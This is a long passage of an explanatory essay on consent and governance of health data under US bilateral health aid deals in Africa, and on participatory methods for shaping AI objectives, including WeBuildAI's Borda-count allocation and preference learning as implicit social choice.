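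The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, is the main international code for medical research. It requires researchers to get people's free and informed consent to collect data that identifies or could identify them, and for any foreseeable later use of that data. If a database will serve many purposes indefinitely, an ethics committee must approve it and monitor its use. A committee may also allow research on stored data without consent when getting consent is impossible or impracticable.

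The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) accept either specific or broad consent for research data. For records from ordinary medical care, they require an informed opt-out, so patients must know about the research use and have a real chance to object. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health adds two conditions that matter a great deal for poor patients: people who withhold consent should not lose essential services, and neither governments nor companies should offer inducements for consenting.

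Since 2024, the Declaration of Helsinki has called on researchers to let participants and their communities share their priorities and help design the research. This is the closest the research ethics codes come to giving beneficiaries a say in a study's goals. But it is separate from consent, so a study can have a signed consent form from every participant without involving them in this way.

The declaration covers medical research on people or on data that could identify them. Governments routinely count cases of malaria or tuberculosis without asking each patient, and a health system could hardly work otherwise. So these codes may not require anyone's consent for an aid agreement under which one government sends another only disease totals.

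### Harms to a group that individuals cannot consent to

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many understood that the research was about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because they settled, no court decided whether the broad consent was valid.

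A more specific consent form would have prevented some of this, since members could have refused the other studies. But even if half of them had knowingly agreed to research on inbreeding, the findings would still have been about the whole tribe, including everyone who had refused.

The San peoples of southern Africa had a similar dispute after geneticists published genome data from four San men in Namibia in 2010. The geneticists had ethics approval and the four men's consent, but San leaders objected that nobody had consulted their organisations and that the publication included conclusions and details they found insulting or private. In 2017 San organisations in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics, which requires researchers to follow a process run by the San Council, from the first idea for a project to its publication. The code adds a collective decision to individual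 consent, which raises the question of who may speak for a community.

Removing names does not prevent this kind of harm. A table showing that HIV is twice as common in one district as in the next identifies no patient, but it can make life harder for everyone in the first district.

### Aid in return for health data

The largest current dispute about health data is over government aid, not an AI system. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had run most American aid. It then began negotiating health agreements with individual countries under its America First Global Health Strategy. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, shows dated agreements with 36 countries, 25 of them in Africa.

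*Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026) describes the template that the agreements follow. The United States at first keeps paying for medicines and health workers, and the partner government gradually takes over the cost. Health data shows whether the country is meeting its targets, which helps determine whether it receives the next instalment. The table compares five countries that responded differently.

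| Country | Outcome | US money over five years | Data terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Signed 4 December 2025, suspended by a court that month, allowed again in May 2026 | Up to $1.6 billion | Aggregate data for seven years |
| Uganda | Signed 10 December 2025 | $1.7 billion | Data sharing for up to seven years |
| Zimbabwe | Refused in February 2026 | $300 million offered | Data and biological samples |
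| Ghana | Refused in April 2026 | $109 million offered | 25 years of health records |
| Zambia | Revised deal dated 8 October 2026 | $1.5 billion | No clauses on individual data or samples |

In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the governments of the United States and Uganda plan to share data for the five years of the deal, and for two more years for reporting, to track results and account to Congress for the money. Uganda is to own the data, and any sharing should need prior written authorisation and comply with Ugandan privacy law. However, the preamble describes the contents as "non-binding expressions of intent", which includes both the safeguards and the aid.

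Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026), in *Digital Colonialism*, a ProPublica investigation, report that the United States will get direct access to nine of Uganda's health data systems, including the central store of health data and the system that manages individual patients' electronic records. Uganda will receive $1.7 billion, which is less than it used to receive, and the amount shrinks every year. Uganda has promised to add $577 million, according to allAfrica's *Inside Uganda's Landmark Health Agreement With Washington*.

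The *Cooperation Framework* (2025) between the United States and Kenya sets out the aid, including $175 million for data systems, and leaves the terms for data to a separate agreement. *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) describes that agreement. Kenya is to provide totals and leave out individual records "to the maximum extent practical". The United States may use the data only for the agreement's purposes, must protect its confidentiality and must report breaches that involve identifiable information. Kenya keeps ownership of the data, and Kenyan law prevails in a conflict. The two governments still have to draw up a list of the systems, users and access levels that the agreement covers, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*.

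Some of the monitoring checks compliance with the Helms Amendment, a 1973 US law that forbids spending American aid on abortion as a method of family planning. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) found that all seven agreements it reviewed give the United States broad access to information for this purpose, and that a country that refuses access can lose its aid. It also found that Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia had promised "any data" the United States requests to check compliance, without explicit privacy safeguards. Uganda has agreed to unannounced visits to clinics. A woman who gives her history to a midwife would have little reason to expect it to be used to enforce a US law on abortion funding.

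At least nine African countries have also signed separate agreements to send the United States biological samples and related data within five days of a request, according to Zimba (2026) in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*, an Associated Press report. The United States may share these with up to ten American organisations outside government, which the agreements do not name, to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied a sample is not guaranteed the resulting medicine. It would have to pay for it, and American domestic need would be met first. Kenya says it has not signed such an agreement, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

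### Ghana, Zimbabwe and Zambia say no

*U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that the five-year deal Ghana refused would have required 25 years of citizens' health records. It quotes the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, who said that ten American entities would have had access without needing Ghana's approval. These details come from China's state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad. The objection is specific and came from the official responsible for data protection, so it is worth taking seriously, but the text of the offer would be better evidence.

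Zimbabwe's government objected that it would supply the raw material for new medicines with no assurance that its people could get them. In September 2026, the United States ended all health assistance to the country. It also announced that it would phase out funding for HIV programs in Namibia. Namibia had reportedly rejected some of the same clauses, although neither government publicly linked the two events.

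Zambia held out and got different terms. Its health minister, Roma Chilengi, said in October that the revised agreement had no conditions on sharing samples, and that the clauses on individual health data had been "completely removed". His statement doesn't rule out sharing aggregate data. The agreement is worth $3.6 billion, of which the United States is to provide $1.5 billion. Reports of the earlier American offers range from $1 billion to $2 billion, so they don't show whether Zambia gave up money to have the clauses removed.

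Zambia's deal is evidence that the United States can give health aid without these clauses, but it may not be a model for other countries. Zambia has copper, cobalt and lithium, and the United States had tried to tie the health money to access for American mining companies. A country with less to offer might end up like Zimbabwe.

Patients did not choose in any of these cases. A Zimbabwean who takes HIV medicine might well have preferred to share her records and keep the aid, and a Ugandan might have preferred to keep her records private even if that meant losing the aid.

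### The case in the Kenyan courts

Kenyans learned about their government's plans from a leak on 2 December 2025, two days before the signing, when the activist Nelson Amenya posted what appeared to be a draft of a related agreement on samples. He warned that the United States would get access to the whole national health database. Ministers and the American ambassador replied that the shared data would not identify anyone, but the agreements were not yet public, according to JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* reports that Kenya held no formal public consultation.

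Okiya Omtatah, a senator and constitutional activist, and the Consumer Federation of Kenya both challenged the agreement in court. Omtatah argued that it violated the constitutional right to privacy and Kenya's data protection laws, and that parliament had not approved the $850 million Kenya promised to spend. On 11 December the High Court suspended the data sharing, and on 19 December it suspended the entire agreement until it could hear the case.

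The government appealed, arguing that the suspension threatened programs serving about 1.4 million Kenyans and that interrupted treatment could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. Its opponents replied that the state had already increased its funding to cover possible shortfalls. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, as allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports. The three judges found that some patients could die without the program, "which is an irreversible consequence", and that the public interest therefore favoured letting it go ahead for now.

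They did not decide whether the deal is lawful, and the questions about privacy, public spending and parliament's role remain open. You and colleagues reported in July that a final ruling was due at the end of October. But the case was still running on 25 November, when the American envoy Carla Benini again defended the deal, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026).

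The judges' reasoning is hard to fault on the facts they had, since a missed course of HIV treatment does more immediate harm than a shared statistic. When one agreement covers both medicines and data, anyone who challenges the data terms can end up having to argue for stopping the medicine. Disclosure can also be irreversible, because Kenya cannot take back information that another government has already seen.

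### How much protection totals give

The United States says that Kenya owns the data, that Kenyan privacy law protects it and that nobody can identify a patient from it. Mignon Houston, a State Department spokesperson, made the first two points within two weeks of the signing, in allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared* (2025), and Benini repeated the third in November. The United States also says it needs the data to detect outbreaks and see what its money achieves.

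The last reason is fair. Uganda's agreement aims to cut annual malaria deaths from 15,945 to 6,014 by 2030, and a donor that never saw the figures could not tell whether its money had helped. Accurate totals would be enough for that, but Uganda's baseline for the accuracy of its health data in the annual audit is 69%, and the only way to find errors in a total is to check it against patients' records. This is a reason to let somebody see the records, but not necessarily an American, since Ugandan auditors could check them and report the result.

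Critics reply that removing names offers limited protection. Munga and Mosero cite studies in which researchers linked supposedly anonymous hospital and insurance data back to named people. Those studies used data on individual patients with the names taken out, and it is much harder to identify someone from totals. It is not always impossible, as an invented example shows. A rural clinic reports how many women aged 15 to 19 are taking HIV medicine:

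| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 15 to 19 on HIV medicine | 6 | 7 |

Neither number identifies anyone on its own, and a rule against publishing totals below five would allow both. But if a neighbour knows that no one left the program and that only one girl of that age started going to the clinic in April, the difference between the two months reveals her diagnosis. Software could reveal diagnoses on a larger scale by comparing many such tables with other data. Health programs can reduce the risk by reporting only for large areas, rounding the numbers or adding small random errors, but these methods make the data less useful for spotting an outbreak in one village.

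The words "to the maximum extent practical" leave a larger gap because they don't specify who decides when totals are no longer practical. Maleche and colleagues add that Kenya may have no effective way to check how the United States uses the data, so it would mostly have to trust the United States to comply.

Fear can do harm even when it is unfounded. In *Datakolonialisme* (Spillebeen, 2026), Amenya, an opponent of the deal, says that many Kenyans refused to give information to community health workers after the plans became public. He offers no figures. If he is right, refusing protected those people but also put them at a disadvantage, because officials may overlook households missing from the records when they decide where to send nurses and medicines.

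### Do the agreements allow the data to train AI models?

None of the clauses that lawyers and reporters quote from these agreements mentions training AI models. Experts disagree about whether the clauses stating the data's purpose restrict later uses. Maleche and colleagues read Kenya's data agreement as expressly prohibiting any use beyond the purposes of the health deal. Munga and Mosero find no binding limit on later uses. They write that the deal neither prohibits nor authorises using Kenyan data on disease-causing organisms for other purposes, and they name training AI models as one possible use.

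The wording that Maleche and colleagues quote supports them on the narrower point, because it limits the United States to uses consistent with the "metrics or activities" of the agreement. A commercial model for discovering drugs would be hard to fit within that limit, but a model that predicts how much HIV medicine Kenya will need next year would fit easily, since supplying medicine is one of the activities. So the clause probably permits some training and rules out some, and a court or the two governments would have to decide which. JURIST's commentary points out that the agreement has no provisions on AI, including on the use of AI to identify people from totals.

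Kenya's Cooperation Framework includes plans to use AI in Kenya's own systems. The two governments intend to add AI to disease surveillance and the forecasting of medical supplies, and machine learning to the software that helps clinicians make decisions. The software for health facilities already runs in 1,500 of them and is to reach 8,000 by 2028. The framework's chapter on data systems contains no rule about which patients' records may be used to train these tools, or about who will decide what the tools should aim for. Models trained on other patients' records without those patients' knowledge could shape the care of Kenyan patients, though the plans do not mean that the United States will train models on Kenyan records.

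Uganda's chapter on data systems does not mention AI. The public cannot check this for most other countries, because the State Department has posted main agreements and some of the agreements on samples, but not the data-sharing agreements. Kenya's data-sharing agreement is public because its health ministry published it.

### What an informed refusal would need

Patients cannot refuse a use of their data that they have never heard of. They would need to know who will receive the data, for how long and for what purpose, and, if the data will train a model, what that model is meant to achieve. In Kenya, even members of parliament had no official text of the agreement with the United States when the government signed it. A clinic notice in a language patients speak, or a brief explanation from the nurse, would come closer to the informed opt-out in the CIOMS guidelines than a document on a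 ministry's website.

She would also need to be able to refuse and still get her medicine. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, described his country's choice to Lerner and Barry-Jester: "If you don't take it, you're going to die." Under the WHO's guidance, an individual should never face such a choice over health data, but the guidance does not bind a donor that negotiates with a whole country. A government could soften the effect by letting patients keep their records out of any shared system and still receive treatment, though the donor would have to accept slightly less complete figures.

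The last requirement is a way to change one's mind, and this is hardest once a model has learned from the data. Deleting a woman's record from a database does not remove its influence on a model that has already used it. The surest remedy is to train the model again without her, which is cheap for a small model and very expensive for a large one. A technique called SISA reduces the cost by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If one woman withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used her record, which is a twentieth of the work. If 20 women withdraw at random, however, they will affect on average

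$$20 \times \left(1 - 0.95^{20}\right) \approx 13$$

of the 20 parts, and most of the saving is gone.

Developers can also limit in advance how much any one person affects a model. A method called differential privacy adds random noise during training so that

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Here D and D′ are two data sets that differ only in one person's record, M(D) is the model trained on D, and S is any set of possible models. P is the probability that training produces a model in S, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one woman's record can change this probability by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. She has much less reason to withdraw, since the model would be nearly the same without her.

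The guarantee weakens quickly as groups grow. With ε = 0.1, the limit for 100 people is e^(100ε), or about 22,000, so the model may depend heavily on what they have in common. The Havasupai would have had the same problem, because a model trained with a method that hides each member's record can still learn something about the tribe and reveal it in its output.

Courts and regulators can order deletion after data has been collected. In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin, a company that had scanned the eyes of around 300,000 Kenyans to build a digital ID, to delete the data it had collected. In 2021 the United States Federal Trade Commission went further and made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In both cases, the authority had jurisdiction over the company. But Maleche and colleagues doubt that Kenya could make the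 American government delete shared health data on time, or control what happens to the data once it is combined with another data set.

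## Participatory methods: what they let beneficiaries decide

Participatory methods bring the people a project affects into its design or management. They can give a patient a say in what a model is for, which being able to withdraw her record from it does not. Development workers used these methods long before anyone applied them to AI. For a beneficiary, the most important difference between the methods is how much she can change. The table uses a phone program for mothers as an example.

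| Participants can change | What mothers could decide | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether to spend the money on phone calls or on transport to the clinic | The budget |
| The objective | Whether calls should go to women who would listen more, women at high medical risk or women who ask for one | That the program makes calls |
| The data | Which facts about them the program records and uses | The objective |
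| The design | Whether every new mother gets at least one call | The objective and the data |
| The interface | The wording, language and hour of the messages | Who gets a call |

A mother who can change only the last row may get a much better service but still have no influence on who gets a call. Labelling preference pairs affects the objective because the labels shape the reward, but labellers can only choose between outputs that somebody else produced.

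### Village maps, advisory boards, workshops and juries

Robert Chambers, a British development scholar, popularised participatory rural appraisal in the early 1990s as an alternative to questionnaires written by visiting experts. Villagers draw maps on the ground, rank households by their own idea of wealth, and score problems with seeds or stones, so nobody has to read. The Indonesian villagers ranked their neighbours in a similar way. The method can change the question, since an agency that arrives to discuss vaccines may learn that the village cares more about water.

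An agency may still do nothing about water after villagers ask for it. David Mosse, an anthropologist who worked on a British-funded farming project in western India, found that villagers learned what the project could supply and asked for that. The project's own priorities were then recorded as the villagers' choices. Public meetings also suited men with time and standing better than women with work to do.

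Community advisory boards have been common in HIV research since about 1990. On these boards, patients, activists and local residents comment on a study's plans, consent forms and recruitment. They normally see a study after funders and researchers have chosen the question, and the researchers do not have to follow their advice. People outside the boards can have more effect. In 2004, sex workers in Cambodia demanded long-term insurance against side effects before they would join a trial of a drug to prevent HIV, and the prime minister stopped the trial.

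In a co-design workshop, participants sketch and try out versions of a system with its designers. Dekker et al., in *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, recommend this for public algorithms because transparency rules and regulation only take effect after developers have done their work. They study a tool for managing supplies in refugee camps. The result depends heavily on who is invited. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes sessions about a city's algorithm with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. An ombudsman hears many complaints and may see patterns that no single resident could, but is still a stand-in for the residents.

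Deliberative panels, such as citizens' juries, recruit a small cross-section of the public. Members hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue for several days and vote on recommendations. In 2019, two English juries of 18 people each considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They favored accuracy for medical uses, but gave explanations at least as much weight for uses such as recruitment. Panels can debate an objective in depth, which a preference pair does not allow. However, the organizers choose the question, and a panel drawn from the general public may include few people who depend on the program.

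Delgado and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, sort participatory projects on a four-step scale: consult, include, collaborate and own. Roughly, those consulted give opinions, those included take part in some design tasks, collaborators share the decisions, and owners control the system and its purpose. The same method can fall at different steps, since a workshop can be used to test button colours or to decide whether to build anything. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on particular details and left the key design decisions to the researchers.

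### Approval for decisions already made

Consultation can do harm if it makes a finished decision look like a joint one. Critics call this "participation-washing" or "validation theater". Participants give their time, and often their data, and the organiser can then say that the community took part. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs: having enough information, being free to agree or refuse, and having the power to shape the outcome. Even perfect consent to data use reaches only the second rung.

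*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises a related objection to methods that collect individual preferences, including preference pairs. Using the example of algorithms that assign students to schools, it argues that these methods may hold back social justice. A family can rank the schools on a form but cannot use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. The mothers in the phone program would have the same problem if they could rank call lists but not ask for a bus. The paper recommends adding more expressive forms of democratic participation rather than dismissing preferences as useless.

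Consultation on details is still worthwhile if the organiser is honest about what can still change. Few people want to attend workshops on every system that affects them. A program can also do without participation when nobody disputes the goal, such as finding the shortest route for a driver. One practical way to tell whether participants were consulted or actually had a say in the decision is to ask what would have happened if they had said no. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) recommends that every project record who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how.

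### What developers do at present

Mushkani compiled 131 participatory AI projects, mainly from the public, civic and humanitarian sectors, and recorded the stages at which people took part. A project could count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
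| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

These numbers look much better than Delgado and colleagues' finding, but the two do not conflict, because Mushkani left out projects without a documented way for people to influence decisions. The collection therefore cannot be used to estimate how common real influence is. It also relies on public documents found mostly through English and German searches, and about half of the projects are in North America and Europe. The low figure for model training matters most for preference-based fine-tuning, because preference labels enter a model at that stage. Even among these selected projects, only 12% involved people in model training.

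Ordinary commercial development involves affected people much less. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. In the survey, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of them. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. So at most about a third of the respondents who knew they were affecting non-users had involved them. Knowing about the effect made no significant difference to whether respondents involved the group.

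By contrast, 58% had involved typical end users, mostly to try out prototypes or test how easy the product was to use. By then the objective is usually settled. None of the ten interviewees described setting it together with users or affected non-users, and nearly all said that managers or a client had imposed it. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Yet when the researchers reviewed guidance on responsible AI from 29 organisations, they found that 26 recommend involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power.

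The survey covered commercial work, so a health ministry or charity may do better, and three quarters of its respondents came from an online panel. A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies of people who develop AI in companies. It similarly found that developers have begun to engage outsiders such as data annotators, end users and domain experts, but often struggle to do so meaningfully. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

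### A food charity whose stakeholders trained the algorithm

One project in Pittsburgh gave participants a much larger role than testing a prototype. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They tended to think of organisations that had received food recently, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly, but was unsure how much extra driving fairness was worth.

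*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let the charity's stakeholders settle that question. The study recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who answered together as one: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to healthy food, and how recently and how often they had received donations.

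From these choices, the researchers fitted a separate formula for each participant:

$$u_i(x) = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here u_i(x) is the value participant i places on giving the food to organisation x, x_j is the organisation's figure for factor j, such as travel time, and β_ij is the weight participant i gives to that factor. Each participant had in effect trained a small personal reward model, whereas standard preference-based fine-tuning would have pooled everyone's choices to train a single model.

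Fifteen participants continued to the later stages. They also wrote scoring rules by hand, then compared their own rule with the formula fitted to their choices, without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the fitted formula and five preferred their own rule. Among the 14 participants with available figures, the fitted formulas correctly predicted 83% of new choices on average, and the handwritten rules 78%.

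People sometimes gave different answers depending on how they were asked. One staff member wrote a rule that favored poor neighbourhoods, but when she chose between paired options, she thought of the day's logistics and favored short drives. She kept the version based on her paired choices because she considered it more realistic. Preference-based fine-tuning normally uses only paired choices, so it would have recorded her preference for short drives but missed her ideal of favoring poor neighbourhoods.

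### How the models voted

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks every eligible organisation. The algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, an old voting method that gives points for every position and not just for first place:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_v w_v\,\big(m - k_v(x)\big)$$

Here m is the number of organisations, k_v(x) is organisation x's position in model v's ranking, and w_v is the number of votes that model has. With three organisations, first place earns two points per vote, second place one and last place none. A staff member sees the 12 highest-scoring organisations and how each group ranked them, then makes the final decision.

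The participants also helped set the weight of each group's vote. All but one thought the weight should depend on the group's role, and the researchers used the average of their proposals.

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

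One staff member therefore had about as many votes as five people from recipient organisations. Participants gave staff the most votes because staff know the whole operation, and even the donors thought donors should have the fewest. This division is defensible, and the people it affected could see it and object. In most preference-based fine-tuning, a group's weight depends on how many labels it happens to supply.

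### Results, and the people who ate the food

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what the staff had done.

| Measure | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
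| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm distributed the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and slightly shortened the drives. Choosing organisations at random would have distributed it even more evenly, with an index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

It is less clear how much of this came from participation. The study compared an algorithm with busy people working from memory. An algorithm written by the staff alone might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one. The results also come from a simulation, so they can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. *WeBuildAI* describes a trial in daily use as the next step.

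The stronger evidence for participation is that the staff learned some of their assumptions were wrong. They had expected volunteers to care most about travel time, but some volunteers weighted the recipients' needs just as highly. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Participants said the process made the algorithm fairer, and several became more sympathetic to the charity. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

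The people who ate the food did not take part. The researchers said that pantries generally do not tell clients where the food comes from, so clients would have had little experience of how the service worked. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, including an animal shelter employee whose model had three votes.

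The privacy problem was real, but a pantry could have put up a notice inviting its clients to take part. Lack of knowledge is a weaker reason for leaving clients out, because a client can say whether a pantry runs out of food before the end of the month without knowing how the food gets there. The people who did take part were also better off than many clients. Of the 16 who described themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and the average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in the next version.

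An invented example shows how much it could matter that clients have no vote. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a mid-distance pantry or a distant pantry in a very poor area. The staff and volunteers rank them in that order, the recipient organisations rank them in reverse, and the donors prefer the mid-distance pantry, then the nearby one. Clients would rank them the same way as the recipient organisations. If clients were given a share of the vote, the other groups' shares would shrink in proportion.

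| Clients' share of the vote | Nearby | Mid-distance | Distant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 141 | 111 | 48 | Nearby |
| 25% | 106 | 108 | 86 | Mid-distance |
| 40% | 85 | 107 | 109 | Distant |

With a quarter of the votes, the clients could not get their favorite but could bring about a compromise.

### Welfare recipients object to a fraud model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that represents welfare recipients and includes some of them, about its Smart Check system. The system scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model learned from historical data and used 15 data points, and a city employee carried out the investigation. The city also tested the model for bias on characteristics such as age and nationality.

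The Participation Council objected to using any model to predict which applicants deserved suspicion, but the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often. The developers corrected for this, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens too often instead. The city itself found the system still "not fair and effective", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

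The alderman in charge decided to stop, and the elected city council agreed in April 2024. According to the project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation "played a crucial role in the development phase". That may be true of the design, but the city overruled the recipients when they wanted to change the question. The city gave up the model after it did badly in the city's own measurements, and the recipients' objection would probably not have stopped it if the pilot had gone well.

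The city had reasons not to treat the objection as a veto. An elected council answers to all residents, including those who pay for benefits, and the pilot produced evidence that nobody had at the start. But the pilot exposed real applicants to a system their representatives had opposed, and some applicants faced investigations because of its mistakes.

Asking other residents would have been a poor substitute. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits predicted how far recipients would trust AI in welfare decisions. They consistently overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. A hypothetical right to appeal made recipients only slightly more trusting and did not overcome their basic opposition. A city that responds to recipients' objections by offering an appeals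 process may therefore be addressing a concern they consider secondary.

### Preference training as an unannounced Borda count

The food charity's participants knew that a Borda count would combine their models' rankings, and they could discuss that method. Developers who fit one reward model to people who disagree use much the same method, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), but they usually don't tell anyone.

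The core of the argument is short. Suppose a developer collects equally many comparisons for every pair of answers, from the same mix of people. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer answer a to answer c, with p(a, a) set to one half. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula means adjusting the rewards r until, for every answer a,

$$\sum_c p(a,c) = \sum_c \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big)$$

The left side adds up the support for a against every answer. Apart from the constant one half, this sum is the average number of answers that people rank below a, which is the Borda score. The right side rises whenever r(a) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda score than another must also have a higher reward.

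In an invented example, 60% of mothers rank message A first, B second and C third. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Message | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of mothers prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. This may be a good outcome, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But if the developer had never included C, A's reward would have been 0.41 above B's. Whoever writes the candidate messages can therefore change which one wins without changing any labels, even if mothers provide every label.

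The count also doesn't measure how much people care. A mother who slightly prefers A counts as much as one who can't reach the clinic without B. If the developer collects more comparisons for some pairs than for others, the result may no longer match the Borda ranking.

### Choosing a policy by its effect on each person

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose to keep each person's answers separate and judge a policy by what it does to each of them. They first estimate how much each option is worth to each person. For a series of choices between two options, A and B, the policy's effect on person n is

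$$U_n = \text{average over choices } z \text{ of } \; \Delta_n(z)\left(P(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Δₙ(z) is how much more option A is worth to person n than option B, and P(z) is the probability that the system picks A. A score of zero means the person does as well as if the system had tossed a coin each time. A positive score means they do better than that, and a negative score means they do worse.

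This makes it simple to add a floor, a limit on how badly the policy may treat anyone. Suppose a system repeatedly sends a mobile clinic to either a town or a remote village. Town residents are 80% of the population, and a visit to the town is worth one unit more to each of them than a visit to the village. To each villager, a visit to the village is worth two units more than a visit to the town.

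| Rule | Chance of going to the town | Effect on a town resident | Effect on a villager | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | +0.50 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| Nobody below −0.5 | 75% | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The floor protects the villagers but leaves the town residents worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, a floor of −0.5 raises the villagers' combined weight from 0.2 to 0.4. At that weight the two destinations are equally good, so the planner can divide the visits between them. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe other limits, such as one that lets people lose something if the public gains enough.

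Researchers tested several rules for combining people's preferences on real choices, including those of 19 stakeholders in a food charity, who had each answered 45 questions. The stakeholders mostly agreed on the direction of each factor, for example that poorer areas should come before richer ones, but disagreed about how much it should count. A rule that in effect follows a randomly chosen participant therefore worked reasonably well. In theory, such a rule can lose almost all of the possible benefit, but only when a small group with very strong preferences opposes a majority with weak ones, and the data contained no such case. The rule also produced the smallest differences in benefit between participants.

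The result is encouraging for programs whose stakeholders share a broad goal, but it provides no evidence about the charity's clients, because the data came from the same volunteers, donors and staff. A floor can only protect someone whose preferences the system has estimated, just as the Social Choice Language Model protects only groups that have a clause.

People disagreed more in a dataset of 2,387 annotators' preferences over chatbot answers. Ordinary preference training, the rule that maximises average benefit and the random-participant rule all left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. A floor on each person's benefit prevented this but lowered the average somewhat, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. To apply such a floor, developers would have to record who gave each label, which standard training data omit. The method also assumes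 that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of measurable features, which would be false for the survey respondents who refused any trade between a child's life and cash.

### Simulated villagers

All of these methods require finding people and asking them, which is expensive, as GiveWell learned in Kenya and Ghana. A language model can simulate thousands of respondents for very little money.

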